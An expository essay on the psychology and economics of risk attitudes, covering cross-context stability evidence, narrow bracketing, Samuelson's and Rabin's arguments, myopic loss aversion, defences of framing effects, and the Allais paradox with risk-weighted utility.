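Questionnaires and imaginary gambles don't show whether people are more consistent when their choices have real consequences. Insurance records can help, because a household that buys several policies makes a real decision about risk each time it chooses a deductible, the part of any loss it will pay itself. A lower deductible means a higher premium but less risk for the household.

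Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, examined the car and home insurance of about 700 American households. They estimated each household's chance of making a claim, worked out how risk-averse it would have to be to choose each deductible, and tested whether one degree of risk aversion could explain all of its choices. They rejected that hypothesis, and many households looked more risk-averse about their homes than about their cars.

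The test assumes that households maximise expected utility and know their own chances of a claim. A family that overestimates the chance of a burst pipe would look more risk-averse in its choice of home insurance than it is. Later, in *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016) assumed stable preferences instead of testing for them. They allowed for theories other than expected utility and used each household's three choices to narrow down the preferences it could have.

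*How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) compared more varied decisions in a larger study, of 12,752 employees of the aluminium company Alcoa. Each employee had chosen insurance for health, prescription drugs, dental care, short-term disability and long-term disability, and had decided how much of their pension contributions to put in low-risk funds. Within each area, the options differed almost only in how much financial risk the employee bore.

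Employees who took more risk than their colleagues in one area tended to take more in others. The correlation between two choices averaged 0.19 or 0.26, depending on the statistical method. The correlation between health and drug cover was about 0.5, but between health cover and pensions it was only about 0.06.

These numbers look low, but even perfectly consistent people would not produce a correlation of 1. Suppose dental cover is so cheap that everyone buys it except the boldest employee, and disability cover is so expensive that nobody buys it except the most timid one. The employees' ranking from boldest to most timid is the same in both areas, yet the correlation between the two choices is close to zero. Einav and colleagues therefore looked for fairer comparisons, and found that a person's other choices predicted each insurance choice at least four times as well as age, sex, pay and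 other personal details did. For pension choices, personal details were the better predictor.

They then counted the employees whose six choices could all come from a single degree of risk aversion. About 30% of employees qualified if the level of caution could differ between areas by the same factor for everyone. If the level had to be the same in every area, the share was 5.3% according to the paper's text and 8% according to its table. Even that share overstates the consistency, because about 5% of employees chose the safest option every time, which any high enough degree of risk aversion would explain.

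Most of the inconsistency came from pension choices. When Einav and colleagues let the level of risk aversion differ for pensions alone, the share of employees whose choices fit together rose back to 28%. Employees were more cautious about insurance than about retirement savings. Around two thirds bought the most generous disability cover, but only 17% put all their pension contributions in the low-risk funds, and about 40% put none there.

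This gap could reflect mistaken beliefs rather than different tastes for risk, because the adjustment for each area could capture either. For health cover, the adjustment was equivalent to everyone expecting about half of the costs they would really face. The gap could also arise if people think about a pension over decades and dental bills over a year.

The size of the stakes matters too. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018), in *Different Contexts*, compared three deductibles with two limits on liability cover, which protects a household against much larger claims. Households kept roughly the same ranking across decisions with similar stakes, but not across those with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit didn't seem to explain the change in ranking.

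### A general tendency to take risks

The Alcoa results suggest that risk attitudes carry over at least weakly from one decision to another, and surveys show a stronger link. In *Individual Risk Attitudes* (2011), Thomas Dohmen and colleagues used a German survey in which about 22,000 people rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, both in general and in driving, financial matters, sport and leisure, careers and health. The correlations between these answers were typically about 0.5, and a single underlying factor accounted for about 60% of the variation.

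People's answers were also related to their behaviour. In a separate experiment with 450 adults, answers to the general question predicted choices between real lotteries and sure sums. In the survey, they were associated with behaviour such as owning shares. Einav and colleagues point out that their predictive power was small in absolute terms but compared well with other predictors.

Renato Frey, Pedroni and colleagues looked for a general factor on a larger scale in *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits* (2017). They gave 1,507 adults 39 measures, including questionnaires, reports of how often people did risky things such as smoking, and paid tasks. A general factor emerged from the questionnaires and extended to the reports of real behaviour. It was also very stable among 109 people who retook the tests six months later. But the paid tasks correlated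 only weakly with the questionnaires. The six inconsistent tests and the stable general factor come from the same research project, and the results differ because of the kind of measure used.

One explanation is that paid tasks measure risk preferences poorly. A person plays a balloon game for a few minutes and may be bored, confused or trying out a strategy, but when asked about risk in general, they can draw on years of memories. An explanation less favourable to questionnaires is that they record a stable self-image, or a habit of ticking high or low numbers. Either could make people's answers agree with one another without making their behaviour more consistent. Einav and his colleagues raise a similar worry about self-reports. The link with smoking and share ownership suggests that self-image and answering habits are not the whole explanation, although smoking is also self-reported.

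In *Beyond money* (2022), Reeck, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues had 304 participants complete the DOSPERT questionnaire and then choose 120 times between a sure sum and a gamble, knowing that one choice would be paid out. A model of the questionnaire answers with a general factor fitted much better than one with only separate factors for each area, though it still fitted poorly by the usual standards. The general factor was also a better predictor than the investing factor of how much extra people demanded for taking a gamble. An adviser might therefore learn more about a client's attitude to financial gambles by also asking about risks outside finance, such as climbing mountains or riding motorbikes.

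In the broadest analysis of stability over time, Alexandra Bagaïni, Rui Mata and colleagues (2025) combined 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people surveyed more than once. Self-reports were more stable than behavioural tasks, but stability varied with age and area of life. Different measures also agreed poorly with one another. So a person's answer to a particular question about risk may be fairly stable, but there is much less reason to think that all the questions measure the same thing.

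### Why rankings can hold while levels move

In the surveys, a stable risk attitude means that people keep their place relative to others. This is compatible with the experiments on framing and pricing, where wording, prices and lists easily shift the level of risk that people accept.

Suppose three people, in each of two contexts, give their certainty equivalents for an even chance of £100 or nothing, which is worth £50 on average.

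| Person | Context A | Context B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | £30 | £48 |
| Ben | £36 | £54 |
| Carla | £42 | £60 |

Everyone's answer rises by £18. Ben and Carla go from risk-averse to risk-seeking, but the order of their answers stays the same and the correlation between the contexts is exactly 1. A researcher could therefore call the group's attitudes perfectly stable from the correlation alone, or call Ben's unstable from his answers alone.

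Real people do not all move by the same amount. A simple way to describe this is to split each answer into parts:

answer = person's general level + context's effect on everyone + person's own deviation in that context

The context's effect on everyone drops out of the correlation, because adding the same sum to every answer leaves the order unchanged. If the deviations are unrelated to one another and vary equally in both contexts, the correlation is

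r = V(level) / [V(level) + V(deviation)]

where V is the variance between people. When the two variances are equal, r is 0.5, about the figure that Dohmen and his colleagues found. In that case, a person's general level explains only half of the differences in any single answer.

The formula also shows how a general factor can be useful even when each answer is a poor guide. Averaging six answers divides the variance of the deviations by six but doesn't change the general level, which then accounts for 1/(1 + 1/6), or about 86%, of the variance in people's averages. This may be why answers about several areas of life predicted paid choices better than answers about investing alone.

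A deviation from someone's usual risk attitude may be random, but it may also be a lasting part of their character. The participants in *The Relevance of Subjective Benefits in Risky Choice Across ten Domains* took very similar risks within each area of life when they repeated the task. Someone can consistently be bold on a mountain but timid with money, which lowers the correlation between the two areas even though the person's preferences are stable.

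Everyone's willingness to take risks can also shift over a lifetime. Dohmen and his colleagues found that it was lower among older people. If a whole generation becomes more cautious at the same rate, each person changes considerably, but their ranking from most to least cautious stays the same.

This distinction matters for financial advice because, as Vlaev and colleagues note, European rules require investment firms to ask clients about their risk preferences. A good questionnaire can identify which clients are more cautious than others, but not whether a particular client should hold 40% or 70% of their savings in shares. That depends on the client's level of risk aversion, and a different question might have produced a different level. The same limit applies to using such a measurement to calibrate an AI system. Einav and colleagues suggest that economists who need a number for risk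 aversion should take it from a decision similar to the one they are modelling. An adviser can do the same by asking about losses and gains on the scale of the client's savings.

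## Judging gambles one at a time or together

People tend to judge each risky decision alone, a habit that economists call narrow bracketing. Broad bracketing means judging a decision together with the others it will be combined with. An adviser who asks a client only about gains and losses on her savings leaves out most of the risks she faces. Her job, house and pension may also do well or badly, and she will live on the total, which most people don't work out. Someone who brackets narrowly may refuse a gamble on its own but welcome it as part of a set.

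### Two decisions on one page

Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to read two decisions before answering either. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. In the first decision, 84% took the sure gain, although the gamble is worth $250 on average. In the second, 87% took the gamble, whose average loss is also $750. Prospect theory predicts both majority choices, and 73% of the students made both.

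Both decisions count, so the combined outcome matters. Someone who takes the $240 and then gambles on the loss has a 25% chance of losing nothing and ending $240 up, and a 75% chance of losing $1,000 and ending $760 down. The table compares this with the opposite pair of choices.

| Pair of choices | 25% chance | 75% chance | Chosen as two decisions | Chosen when added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain, gamble on the loss | Win $240 | Lose $760 | 73% | 0% |
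| Gamble on the gain, sure loss | Win $250 | Lose $750 | 3% | 100% |

The second pair has the same probabilities as the first and is $10 better either way. Economists say it dominates the first, so anyone who prefers more money to less should choose it, whatever their attitude to risk. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the totals to another 86 people, all of them chose it. Real money made little difference. With the sums divided by 50 and one person in ten playing for real, 60% of a further 126 people still chose the dominated pair, and 6% chose the better one.

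In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) repeated the test in London with sums of up to £10. With real stakes, 28% of 53 people chose the dominated pair, compared with Tversky and Kahneman's 60%. The share was lower partly because only about half of these participants took the sure gain. With imaginary stakes, the share was 34%, rising to 54% when the sums were a hundred times larger. None of the 45 people who saw the real-money options added together chose the dominated pair.

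Rabin and Weizsäcker also surveyed a representative sample of Americans about imaginary gambles. On the original problem, 66% chose the dominated pair, but only 6% did when they saw the totals. In another problem, one pair of choices led to an even chance of losing $1,000 or breaking even, and the other to an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $100. About half chose the worse pair, and 29% did when they saw the totals. Rabin and Weizsäcker have no good explanation for the 29%, but it means narrow bracketing can't be the only reason people make dominated choices.

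People bracketed narrowly in about 89% of decisions, according to an estimate based on all the survey answers. The estimate assumes that people have the same preferences and differ only in how they bracket. Education had no significant effect on how often people made dominated choices.

These tests can show that someone isn't bracketing broadly, but they provide little information about people who avoid the dominated pair. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, designed an experiment that could classify each person. Participants divided up several budgets, and only the total counted. The same budget appeared in more than one problem, each time with different other budgets. A narrow bracketer should divide it the same way every time, while a broad bracketer should adjust to the other budgets. In the 2024 version, narrow bracketing best described 74% of people, broad bracketing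 13% and a mixture of the two 6%. But "best described" is a fairly weak standard. In the 2020 version, only 40 to 43% of people passed a strict test of narrow bracketing, and about half failed the tests of both narrow and broad bracketing.

*Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices* (2021) gives evidence that avoiding the effort of combining choices doesn't fully explain why people bracket narrowly. In an online experiment about how much work people would do for pay, bracketing changed their average willingness to work by 13 to 28%, even though the choices were very simple to combine.

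### Why any change in risk attitude can cost money

The $240 problem depends on people being cautious about gains and bold about losses, but Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that a much smaller change in attitude to risk is enough. Someone who is always risk-averse might find an even chance of £0 or £100 exactly as good as a certain £40, giving up £10 of expected value to avoid the risk. If the sums are £1,000 and £1,100, she might be less cautious and find the gamble as good as a certain £1,048, giving up only £2.

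Now suppose she faces two decisions at once. Offered £41 or the smaller gamble, she takes the £41. Offered £1,047 or the larger gamble, she takes the gamble. She will end up with £1,041 or £1,141. If she had made the opposite choices, she would have ended up with £1,047 or £1,147, with the same probabilities. She paid £9 to avoid a risk in one decision and accepted an identical risk in the other, where avoiding it would have cost only £3.

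A narrow bracketer is safe from this only if adding a fixed sum to every outcome never changes how much she would pay to avoid the risk. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, and they widely agree that it isn't the best description of real people. Grouping only some decisions together doesn't remove the problem. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) extends the result to partial groupings, such as judging all of one's investments together but separately from one's salary. It also finds that larger groups make dominated choices easier to avoid.

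### Samuelson's colleague

Grouping also matters when someone faces the same bet many times. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering some lunch colleagues a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would accept 100 such bets.

A single bet wins $200 or loses $100 on a coin toss, so it is worth $50 on average and loses money half the time. A series of 100 bets is worth $5,000 on average. It loses money only if the bettor wins 33 tosses or fewer, since 33 wins bring in $6,600 and 67 losses cost $6,700. The chance of that is about 1 in 2,300, and the chance of losing more than $1,000 is about 1 in 62,000.

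Samuelson nevertheless thought his colleague was making a mistake. Suppose the colleague has played 99 tosses and may choose whether to play the last. If he would refuse a single bet whatever his wealth, he would refuse this one too, so he must prefer 99 tosses to 100. By the same argument he must prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. Samuelson believed his colleague was looking only at the small probability of losing and forgetting that he could lose as much as $10,000.

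The argument holds only if the man would refuse the bet at every level of wealth he could reach during the series. In a footnote, Samuelson accepted that someone who would take the bet when richer might reasonably agree to a long series. *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) shows that this exception is narrower than it looks. For people who become less cautious as they grow richer, adding more bets generally raises the wealth they need before they will accept. With one common utility function, somewhat more cautious than Bernoulli's, a person needs $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets and $1,103 to accept eleven. Losing all eleven would cost $1,100, so $1,103 is just enough to avoid losing everything.

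Whelan's numbers support Samuelson's logic, but they also make the colleague's first answer hard to explain. Whelan counts future earnings as part of wealth, so the colleague, a professor, surely had more than $401. With that utility function, he should have accepted both the single bet and the series.

### Rabin's theorem

In *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000), Rabin showed that the difficulty does not depend on the choice of utility function. Suppose someone maximises the expected utility of total wealth, and each extra dollar is worth no more to her than the one before. If she would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

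To see why, call the utility of the last $100 she owns one unit.

1. She refuses the bet, so the next $110 must be worth at most one unit to her.
2. If she were $110 richer, she would refuse again. The $110 after that is therefore worth no more than the $100 just below it, which is worth at most 10/11 of the previous $110.
3. Each further $110 is in turn worth at most 10/11 of the one before. The total can never exceed 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …, which comes to 11 units. No prize, however large, can be worth more to her than that.
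4. Losses work the other way. At each level of wealth, losing $100 must hurt at least as much as gaining $110 would help. The first two hundreds she loses therefore cost her at least one unit each, the third at least 1.1, the fourth at least 1.2, and the tenth about 2. Together, the ten cost at least 14 units.

A loss of $1,000 costs her at least 14 units and the best possible gain brings at most 11, so she refuses the bet.

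Refusing the small bet implies only a slight difference in value between one dollar and the next, but these differences multiply over larger sums. Rabin calculates that someone who always refuses an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 must value a dollar at most 1/2,000 as much once she is about $900 richer. The same assumptions imply that Samuelson's colleague would refuse an even chance of losing $200 or winning $20,000.

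Rabin shows that turning down a small gamble over a limited range of wealth is enough to produce strange results, so the argument doesn't depend on knowing what someone would do at every level of wealth. Suppose a risk-averse person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000. Then at $340,000 she must refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. Above $350,000, the theorem assumes only that she doesn't become risk-seeking.

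Refusing the $110 bet is not necessarily foolish. The theorem shows that the diminishing utility of total wealth cannot explain a person's refusal unless she also refuses bets that almost everyone would take. She may care about gains and losses themselves. This is compatible with expected utility theory, because its axioms allow outcomes to be changes in wealth rather than totals, but the way a bet is worded could then affect her choices.

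Rabin's explanation is loss aversion. Suppose Samuelson's colleague gave losses 2.25 times the weight of gains and otherwise valued each dollar equally. One bet would be worth half of $200 minus half of $225, or −$12.50, so he would refuse it. If he judged two bets together, he would have a quarter chance of winning $400, a half chance of winning $100 and a quarter chance of losing $200. The pair would be worth $100 + $50 − $112.50, or $37.50, so he would accept it. The colleague actually told Samuelson that he would refuse two bets as well, which is consistent with giving losses more than three times the weight of gains.

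Loss aversion therefore explains why he refuses one bet and accepts a hundred. It also predicts that if someone offered him one bet a day for 100 days and he judged each alone, he would refuse them all and give up $5,000 on average. Loss aversion over small bets depends on narrow bracketing. As Ellis and Freeman point out, everyone faces other risks, so a person who bracketed broadly would combine the $100 bet with larger uncertainties such as next year's pay or the price of a house. The bet would rarely decide whether the year ended in a gain or a loss, so loss aversion would hardly affect the choice.

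### How often investors decide

Shares usually rise over long periods but often fall over short ones, so an investor who judges them year by year sees more losses than one who judges them over 20 years. In 1995 the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler argued that loss aversion combined with frequent evaluation could explain why investors demand such high returns to hold shares. They called this combination myopic loss aversion.

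Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters tested the idea in 1997. In each of nine rounds, participants decided how much of a sum to stake on a lottery with a one-third chance of a profit of 2.5 times the stake and a two-thirds chance of losing the stake. One group decided and saw the result every round. The other decided once for every three rounds and saw the three results together. A stake in a single round loses money 67% of the time, but the same stake in each of three rounds loses money overall only if all three fail, which happens 30% of the time. The group that decided three rounds at a time staked more.

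A lottery that often wipes out the whole stake is unlike an ordinary investment. In 2017, John Beshears and colleagues used more realistic returns, paid participants more than $200,000, and found no effect. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, tested for the effect again with 2,245 students and six versions of the task. They found it in all six, with Cohen's d between 0.27 and 0.45. In the most realistic version, the investment gained 25% or lost 10% in each of 30 rounds, and the returns accumulated. People who decided in blocks invested 12 percentage points more of their money than those who decided one round at a time.

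Schwaiger and colleagues suggest that earlier studies were too small to detect the weaker effects. Their result is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to all-or-nothing lotteries. However, their participants were students who spent about ten minutes on the task and earned about €2.50. An investor who waits months between results might behave differently, and one of Beshears and colleagues' experiments, with a week between rounds, found no effect.

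People often cite these experiments as evidence that investors should look at their accounts less often. But the group that saw results in blocks also made fewer decisions, so either difference could have caused the effect. *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (2025), by the same three researchers, describes two large studies that varied the two separately. The effect came mainly from how often people could change their investments, not from how often they saw the results. If this holds outside the laboratory, a pension provider that sends fewer statements but still lets customers switch funds every day should expect little change in how much risk those customers take.

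### Twenty-three managers and one chief executive

Organisations can bracket narrowly by dividing decisions among their staff. In his book *Misbehaving* (2015), Thaler recalls asking 23 executives from one company to imagine an investment for their own division with an even chance of making $2 million or losing $1 million. Only three would accept it. Thaler then asked the chief executive how many of the 23 investments he would like the company to make, and he wanted all of them.

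Together, the projects would earn $11.5 million on average. The company would lose money only if seven or fewer succeeded, and the chance of that is 4.7%. If it left the decision to each manager, it would get three projects and an average profit of $1.5 million.

Thaler's story is an anecdote about imaginary projects, and narrow bracketing is only part of the explanation. A manager might lose their job if their project failed but could expect a modest bonus if it succeeded, so refusing may be sensible even after thinking about all 23 projects. The chief executive would have to change how the company rewards its managers, perhaps by judging them on the quality of their decisions rather than the results.

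### When pooling makes a gamble safer

The chief executive's answer is right only if the projects succeed or fail largely independently. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a slump in which every project fails, and that otherwise each project succeeds independently with a probability of 62.5%. Any single project still has a 50% chance of success (80% of 62.5%), so a manager looking at one division would notice no difference. The table shows the chance that the company loses money overall.

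| Number of projects | Fully independent | 20% chance of a shared slump | All depend on the same event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 23 | 4.7% | 20.1% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 20.0% | 50% |

Pooling projects averages out the risks specific to each one but not the risks they share. If a slump is possible, going from 23 projects to 100 barely changes the chance of a loss, but it raises the company's loss in a slump from $23 million to $100 million. A developer who sets one policy for many AI agents may also face shared risk, since agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake.

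The second condition is that no single loss should be ruinous. If a gambler takes Samuelson's bets one at a time and starts with only $100, a loss on the first toss ends the series before later wins can make up for it. The gambler has about a 62% chance of eventually going broke, compared with just under 1% when starting with $1,000. The odds on each toss are the same and the tosses are independent in both cases, but the richer gambler is more likely to survive long enough to benefit from the favourable odds.

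If a gamble can ruin whoever takes it, repeating it makes ruin more likely. Suppose a company takes on 100 independent projects, each with a 99% chance of a large profit and a 1% chance of bankrupting the company. Its chance of surviving all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A manager who refuses such a project because of that risk is not bracketing too narrowly, and a chief executive who wanted all 100 would be making a serious mistake.

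Samuelson advised dividing a risk instead of adding more of the same size. By this advice, his colleague should have asked for 100 bets in which he could win $2 or lose $1. Together, these have the same expected gain as the single bet he refused, $50, and the same maximum loss, $100, but the chance of losing anything falls from one in two to about 1 in 2,300. By contrast, an insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles the most each of its owners could lose, unless it doubles the number of owners too.

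## Which shifts in risk attitude are mistakes

A manager who refuses a favourable project may be protecting the company from ruin or wasting its money, and an observer can't tell which from the refusal alone. Changes in risk attitude are just as hard to judge from outside. A hungry bird that switches to the unpredictable patch has not made a mistake, but the students who picked a pair of options that left them $10 worse off whatever happened clearly did. Framing effects are harder to judge because neither of the two conflicting choices has to be bad on its own.

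### The argument from invariance

The case against framing effects is short:

1. The two descriptions name the same options.
2. A rational person's preference between options does not depend on how someone describes them.
3. People's preferences reverse when the description changes.
4. So people whose preferences reverse in this way are irrational.

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, quote and reject Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 conclusion that "no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate". Tversky and Kahneman reasoned that an accurate theory has to include framing effects, while a theory of how people ought to choose has to rule them out.

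Preferences do reverse, although fewer individuals may switch than the original experiment suggests. McKenzie and colleagues gave the same people both versions of a slightly modified disease problem. Among those who passed a comprehension question, 71% chose the sure option when they read about lives saved and 55% when they read about deaths. About 20% gave different answers to the two versions. Others may have repeated their first answer only because they remembered it. The more serious disputes concern the other two premises.

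### Whether the descriptions name the same options

In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), the psychologist David Mandel argued that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved. People often use numbers this way. For example, an employer who asks for two references will not object to three.

Suppose a reader expects 250 survivors when told that 200 people will be saved, and 450 deaths when told that 400 will die. By this reading, the sure programme saves 250 people in the first version and 150 in the second, while the gamble saves 200 on average in both. A reader who wants to save as many people as possible on average should therefore choose the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second.

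When Mandel added the word "exactly" to the sure options, the framing effect disappeared. In another of his experiments, the effect appeared among people who read the number as a minimum but not among those who read it as exact. However, Data Colada repeated the "exactly" test with larger samples and still found the framing effect. DeKay's complete descriptions, which state both how many live and how many die, also rule out the "at least" reading, and a gap of 10 percentage points remained. McKenzie and colleagues add that this reading is implausible for gambles with money, since nobody takes a sure loss of $4 to mean $4 or more. Mandel's argument is probably a valid defense for some of the people who switch, but not for all of them.

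Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, argues more generally that researchers can't judge people's rationality from their different responses to two descriptions unless the descriptions are equivalent. The disease problem fails a simple test of meaning from the linguist Bart Geurts. "It's good that 200 people will be saved" is a natural sentence, but "it's good that 400 people will die" is shocking. But it is unclear why this difference should matter to someone choosing a programme, if both statements lead them to expect the same number of survivors.

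### What a speaker's wording gives away

A listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call descriptions information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the listener's choice from which one the speaker used. By this standard, "85% of patients survive" and "15% of patients die" are often not equivalent. A doctor is more likely to mention survival if the survival rate is higher than usual, so a patient who hears about survival has some reason to think well of the treatment.

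Sher and McKenzie gave people a full cup and an empty cup, and asked them to pour half the water into the empty cup and then put a "half-empty" cup at the edge of the table. People tended to choose the cup that had been full. In another experiment, people describing a research team's record were more likely to mention its successes if they had read that the team was strong.

Leong and colleagues tested whether such inferences can produce a framing effect. In their 2017 experiment, people rated a basketball player more highly when they read that he "made 40% of shots" than when they read that he "missed 60%". Another group estimated how well a typical player shoots, and gave lower estimates after reading the "made" version. A third group read both percentages, so the record was not framed either way, along with one of these estimates. Those given the lower estimate rated the player more highly,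 much as those who read the "made" version had. People who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess what was typical, showed a much smaller framing effect.

This is a good defence of a patient who is encouraged by a survival rate, but it doesn't yet extend to risk attitudes. In the disease problem, the same wording applies to both the sure option and the gamble. The switch would be a sensible inference only if speakers who talk about lives saved were hinting that the sure option is better, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established this. The defence is more promising for the effect of menus. A client whose adviser offers only cautious pension funds might reasonably infer that the adviser thinks caution suits them.

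### Regret, blame and how finely to divide outcomes

One can also deny that two options are the same by counting a person's feelings as part of the outcome. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a single random draw determines what both lotteries pay.

| Chance of the draw | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
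| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Two lotteries each have a 20% chance of paying €30. The first also has a 42% chance of paying €9, compared with 38% for the second, so anyone who cares only about money should choose the first. But someone who chooses it has a 20% chance of getting nothing and knowing that the second would have paid €30. With the second lottery, the most they can miss out on is €21. When Graham Loomes and colleagues offered 90 people the same choice in 1992, with prizes of £10 and £3, 42% chose the second lottery. If missing out causes real regret, they may have been giving up a little money to avoid it.

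Regret of this kind can't justify a switch in the disease problem, because the two programmes have the same possible results under either wording, but blame might. Suppose a health minister knows that newspapers will print her briefing, and that readers will be angrier about a plan if it is described with the words "400 people will die". The two wordings then have different consequences for her, so choosing differently is consistent, if self-serving. This justification fails if nobody else will see the briefing.

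In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome showed that such excuses can explain away even circular preferences. His character Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because refusing the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a circle, which transitivity forbids. Maurice can reply that staying at home after refusing the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing Rome, so there is no circle.

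But the saver with two brochures could say the same about £12,000 described as a gain and £12,000 described as a loss. Without some limit on such claims, any pattern of choices would satisfy the axioms.

Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may well count as such a difference, but the wording of a brochure that the saver will have thrown away by the time she spends the money does not. To apply the rule, however, we must first judge what is worth caring about, and the axioms provide no basis for that judgment. The rule is also no help to someone who believes, as David Hume did, that a preference can't be irrational in itself.

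### Whether a rational preference can depend on the description

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues against the second premise, most fully in his book *Frame It Again* (2020). He accepts that two descriptions can refer to the same act, but he thinks a rational person may value the act differently under each. In one of his examples, the Greek king Agamemnon has to sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail. Agamemnon would rather obey the goddess Artemis than fail his fleet, and would rather fail his fleet than murder his daughter. He knows that obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks each description brings out a genuine reason, and that someone who could see the act in only one way would understand it less well.

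Bermúdez set out the case again in a 2022 article, which drew more than two dozen replies. One objection is that Agamemnon's rankings hold only other things being equal. He prefers obedience to failure and failure to murder, but he hasn't decided how to rank an act that is both obedience and murder. Another is that a theorist can treat the description as part of what Agamemnon is choosing. This keeps the rule that rational preferences ignore mere redescription, but risks making the rule empty in the way Broome described. Critics also asked whether people choose their frames rationally, since researchers choose the frame in experiments and sellers choose it in shops.

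Agamemnon's dilemma is very different from a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, and Bermúdez does not use his theory to defend simple risky-choice framing effects. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, suggests extending the theory to these effects, arguing that moral reasons may explain the reversals in many of the classic experiments. In the disease problem, it is reasonable both to want to guarantee that some people survive and to want to give everyone a chance, and the two wordings may draw attention to different aims. But a health official who has seen both wordings is aware of both aims and must still choose. If the official's choice keeps changing to match the wording of the latest briefing, whoever writes the briefings is making the decision.

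### When neither option is better

McKenzie and colleagues think the stronger objection is that the argument assumes complete preferences. Completeness, an axiom of expected utility theory, requires that for any two options, a person either prefers one or finds them exactly equal.

Suppose someone can say only that an even chance of £100 or nothing is worth somewhere between £35 and £45 to them. They have no preference between the gamble and £40, and they would be just as unsure if the £40 were raised to £41. If they valued the two options exactly equally, the extra £1 would make them prefer the money. If they take the £40 under one description and the gamble under another, neither choice is a mistake, because neither goes against anything they value.

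This defence has limits that researchers could test. The same person should refuse £30 for the gamble and accept £50, whatever the wording. A framing effect that persisted at those prices would show that at least one answer was wrong. The defence also covers only single choices. If the person sells the gamble for £36 on Monday and buys it back for £44 on Tuesday, both prices are within the range, but the person ends up with the same gamble and £8 less.

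McKenzie and colleagues accept that choices which are harmless separately can be costly when combined, as in the experiments on dominated pairs. They doubt that such carefully arranged combinations are common outside the laboratory. That seems too optimistic for people who trade often, or who deal with someone who can choose the wording and benefit from how it changes their choices.

### Risk attitudes that expected utility theory forbids

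A shift between options that are really different can still break one of the other axioms. The most disputed of these is independence. In 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais gave Savage choices much like the following, in which someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
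| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so the independence axiom requires people to ignore them. Without those tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. No utility function lets expected utility theory account for preferring both A to B and D to C.

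Buchak's risk-weighted theory can accommodate the Allais preferences. Suppose nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, and that the chooser gives a probability p the weight r(p) = p². To value a gamble with more than two outcomes, the chooser starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each improvement in utility, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

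- A is worth 1.
- B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2 − 1) = 0.9901.
- C is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.
- D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.

This person chooses A and D. With the same utilities, an expected utility maximiser would choose B and D, since B has an expected utility of 1.09. The choices differ because, for this person, raising the chance of at least $1 million from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to a gamble's value, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021.

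The theory also allows someone with a single, unchanging attitude to risk to show the fourfold pattern. Suppose someone values every dollar equally but has r(0.05) = 0.13 and r(0.95) = 0.79, as in Tversky and Kahneman's weights for gains. They value a 5% chance of winning $100 at $13 and a 95% chance at $79. They value a 5% chance of losing $100 at −$21 and a 95% chance at −$87. They are therefore risk-seeking for the unlikely gain and the likely loss, and risk-averse for the likely gain and the unlikely loss.

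Even refusing the small bets in Rabin's theorem is less of a problem. Someone with r(p) = p² who values each dollar equally would value an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at −$47.50, and so refuse it. They would still accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $3,500, which they would value at $125. This assumes they judge each bet separately from the other risks they face.

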